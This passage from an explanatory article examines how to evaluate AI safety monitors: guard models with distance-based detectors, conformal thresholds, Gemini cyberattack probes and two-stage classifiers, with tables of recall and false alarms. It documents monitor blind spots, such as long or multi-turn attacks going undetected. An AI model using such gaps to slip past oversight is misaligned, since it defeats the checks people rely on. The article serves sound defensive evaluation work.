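Here x is the list of the guard model's activations at the end of the new conversation, μ is the average of these activations over safe training conversations, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how widely the activations spread in each direction. If the training activations have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point 5 units from the average has a distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 10 if it lies in the second.

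The researchers added the two scores together:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

They chose the largest weight λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures. They then reset the threshold to keep false alarms on familiar safe conversations at 1%.

The detector raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, and from 31.3% to 38.1% over the seven unfamiliar types alone. Recall rose most for jailbreaks, by 18 percentage points, and by less than two points for insecure code. But the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations, because its distance measure rates a change of language as far more unusual than a dangerous security flaw in a program.

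Other detectors give different trade-offs. Adding perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text) to the guard model gave an average recall of 43.1% and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili. Perplexity worked well for sycophancy, where flattery makes many words unusual, but not for tool deception, where a few odd words barely change the average over a long conversation. The researchers also had a separate language model rate its own uncertainty about whether each conversation was safe. Combining that rating with the guard score gave 41.2% recall and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili.

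The false alarms on Swahili were easy to reduce once identified. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. However, MOOD contains no unsafe conversations in Swahili. The original guard model flagged nothing in that language, so once the detector treats it as familiar, unsafe Swahili conversations may go undetected. Before making this repair, a developer should test the monitor on unsafe examples in the same language.

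A mix of 500 Swahili conversations and 500 conversations with insecure code shows how little we can learn about these monitors from their accuracy. The last row of the next table assumes that recall on insecure code stays at 1.8% after the repair.

| Monitor | Unsafe, missed | Harmless, flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| With detector | 491 | 492 | 1.7% |
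| With detector and 20 Swahili examples | 491 | 38 | 47.1% |

The guard model gets 50% accuracy by labelling everything safe. With the detector, accuracy falls below 2%, and the monitor looks like the deception probes that ranked their cases backwards. Reversing its labels would give 98.3% accuracy on this mix, but the monitor would then miss most familiar unsafe conversations, which it now catches.

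The repaired monitor catches nine more unsafe conversations than the guard model alone but raises 38 more false alarms, so it is less accurate. Its expected harm is still lower if a miss is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. Before the repair, a miss would have had to be about 55 times as harmful.

### The review load when unsafe cases are rare

Unsafe conversations are usually much rarer in practice than in these tests. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are unsafe, 10,000 are harmless and in Swahili, and the other 989,900 resemble the safe training data. At a 1% false alarm rate, the guard model flags about 9,899 of those 989,900. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 330 hours.

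If the 100 unsafe conversations are of the familiar kind, the guard model catches about 91. If they are divided evenly among MOOD's seven unfamiliar types, it catches about 31. The number of flags falls only from about 9,990 to 9,930, a smaller change than chance alone would typically produce. Accuracy is 99.0% in both cases, and a monitor that flagged nothing would score 99.99%. An operator who watched only the number of flags or the accuracy would not notice that the monitor had started missing most of the unsafe conversations.

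For the unfamiliar types, the three versions of the monitor compare as follows, again assuming that the repair doesn't change recall.

| Monitor | Unsafe caught, of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31 | 9,899 | 319 |
| With detector | 38 | 19,739 | 519 |
| With detector and 20 Swahili examples | 38 | 10,659 | 281 |

The detector doubles the review load even though Swahili makes up 1% of the traffic, and it raises about 1,400 false alarms for each additional catch. After the repair, it raises about 110 for each additional catch, a lower ratio than that of the guard model's own flags.

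Small errors in the false alarm rate also matter when a monitor screens many messages. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day. A false alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750. The researchers chose thresholds for a 1% rate on one set of emails and tested them on another. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the rate on the second set was 4%. The model gave only 11 different scores, so there were few thresholds to choose from.

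They got better control from conformal calibration, which compares each new email with a separate set of n legitimate ones:

p = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags the email if p is at most 1%. With 2,000 legitimate emails for comparison, this happens when at most 19 of them score at least as high as the new one. This rule cut Claude's false alarm rate to 0.8% but lowered its recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. The method guarantees an average false alarm rate of at most 1%, but only for emails from the same distribution as the comparison set.

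Some monitors in use raise alerts on far less than 1% of what they check. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on a system at OpenAI that checked tens of millions of the company's internal coding sessions with AI agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none led to an alert at the highest level. A 1% false alarm rate would have produced at least 100,000 alerts for every ten million sessions.

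A detector can also monitor the whole stream of inputs for shifts instead of flagging single conversations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such detectors with four safety classifiers. The detectors caught 91.5% of shifts and gave false alarms in 5.6% of the streams that had not shifted. After an alarm, staff could label a small sample of the new traffic to see which errors the change causes, which would take much less work than reviewing 9,840 Swahili conversations.

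### How Google tested probes for Gemini

Google's developers faced similar choices when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained these small classifiers on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose the thresholds on validation data and measured the errors on test data, with no prompts shared between the sets. Each test set also differed in kind from the training and validation data. For example, the everyday prompts in the test were all about coding, unlike any of those used to choose the thresholds.

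The researchers report nine error rates instead of a single accuracy figure. Four are false alarm rates, on short everyday prompts, very long everyday prompts and two kinds of harmless security question that resemble attacks. The other five are miss rates for different kinds of attack. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on everyday prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

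It may seem odd to give misses a tenth of the weight of everyday false alarms. But the weights multiply rates, and a 1% miss rate represents far fewer cases than a 1% false alarm rate when attacks are rare. With a base rate b, the relative cost that these weights imply is:

cost per miss / cost per false alarm = (5 / 50) × (1 − b) / b

The weights make a miss count about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, but only about 10 times as much if one in 100 is. A developer who copies such weights for a service with a different base rate therefore changes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm.

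The hardest shift for some probes was to longer prompts. The first three probes in the table were trained only on short prompts, and most of the long prompts contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

| Monitor | Short everyday prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long everyday prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
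| Highest-score probe | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The plain attention probe and the highest-score probe make similar errors on short prompts but opposite errors on long ones. On an even mix of long attacks and long everyday prompts, they would be 56% and 59% accurate, respectively, but the attention probe would let through most of the attacks, while the highest-score probe would block most of the harmless prompts.

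The way each probe combines its scores probably explains the difference. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, so a short attack can have little effect on the score of a very long prompt. The highest-score probe adds up the highest values that any tokens reach, so harmless tokens have more chances to score high in a longer prompt. The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It performed almost as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them, although that probe cost 22 times as much to train.

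A monitor with a low overall error rate can still miss many attacks of a particular kind. The plain attention probe's weighted test error was 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model. But the probe missed 88% of long attacks, while Flash Lite missed 55%. The rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.6% but missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

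The researchers also tested a combination in which a probe passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. An attack that gets a low score from the probe never reaches Flash, so the combination can correct only the probe's errors on prompts with intermediate scores.

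Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate the running cost of such two-stage monitors as:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless inputs that go on to the second stage, because harmful ones are too rare to affect total compute. If the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute per input as the second and sends on 5% of inputs, the system uses 5.1% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. In this design, the first stage treats every low-scoring input as harmless and doesn't send it on, so the system's recall can't exceed the first stage's.

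### What to report besides accuracy

The most useful thing to publish about a safety monitor is its confusion matrix for each test set, in counts rather than percentages, which can hide very small samples. In the Gemini report, every false alarm rate for harmless multi-turn security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the test set probably had 61 such conversations. The rolling-window probe's rate of 11.5% would then mean seven false alarms, with a 95% interval for the rate from 6% to 22%.

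The test sets should include unfamiliar harmless cases as well as unfamiliar unsafe ones. Without the Swahili conversations, MOOD's combined monitor would have looked better than the guard model on all eight unsafe sets, with no visible drawback. The developer should also describe what the training data contain, since a reader can't otherwise tell which tests are unfamiliar. Any average over several sets should come with a list of those sets.

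Recall should be reported with the false alarm rate at the same threshold, measured on data that wasn't used to choose the threshold. The actual false alarm rate may differ from the developer's target by a factor of four, as it did for Claude in the email tests.

AUROC is a poor guide to recall at a strict threshold, because false alarm rates from 0.1% to 1% take up less than 1% of the width of the ordinary ROC curve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore plot false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, where the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up half the width. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared the recall of seven monitors at a 1% false alarm rate. Their recall was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high on harmful requests that the protected model would refuse anyway as on those it would answer, although most had an AUROC above 0.85. A separate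 recall figure for the requests that the model would answer is therefore useful.

The report should state how heavily it weights misses against false alarms and show how the results change with that weighting. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high, and they published both sets of results. With the higher weight, the share of short everyday prompts that the rolling-window probe flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, and the share of short attacks it missed fell from 17% to 9%. Readers with different priorities can use such results to choose another balance.

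A report on a safety monitor should also give the expected base rate, the number of flags per day, and what happens to a flagged case. Sending a request to a weaker model, blocking it, and passing it to a human reviewer have different consequences, so a false alarm rate that is acceptable for one may not be acceptable for another.

Finally, developers should report figures from live use alongside test results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, or about 19 conversations. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives refusal rates from the first week of use. These figures help estimate the burden on users but give no information about misses. OpenAI's monitor of coding sessions flagged every incident that employees had separately reported,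 which is some evidence of good recall, but only for incidents that people noticed. To estimate how many other incidents a monitor misses, the developer has to label a random sample of unflagged cases and publish the sample size and the number of misses found.
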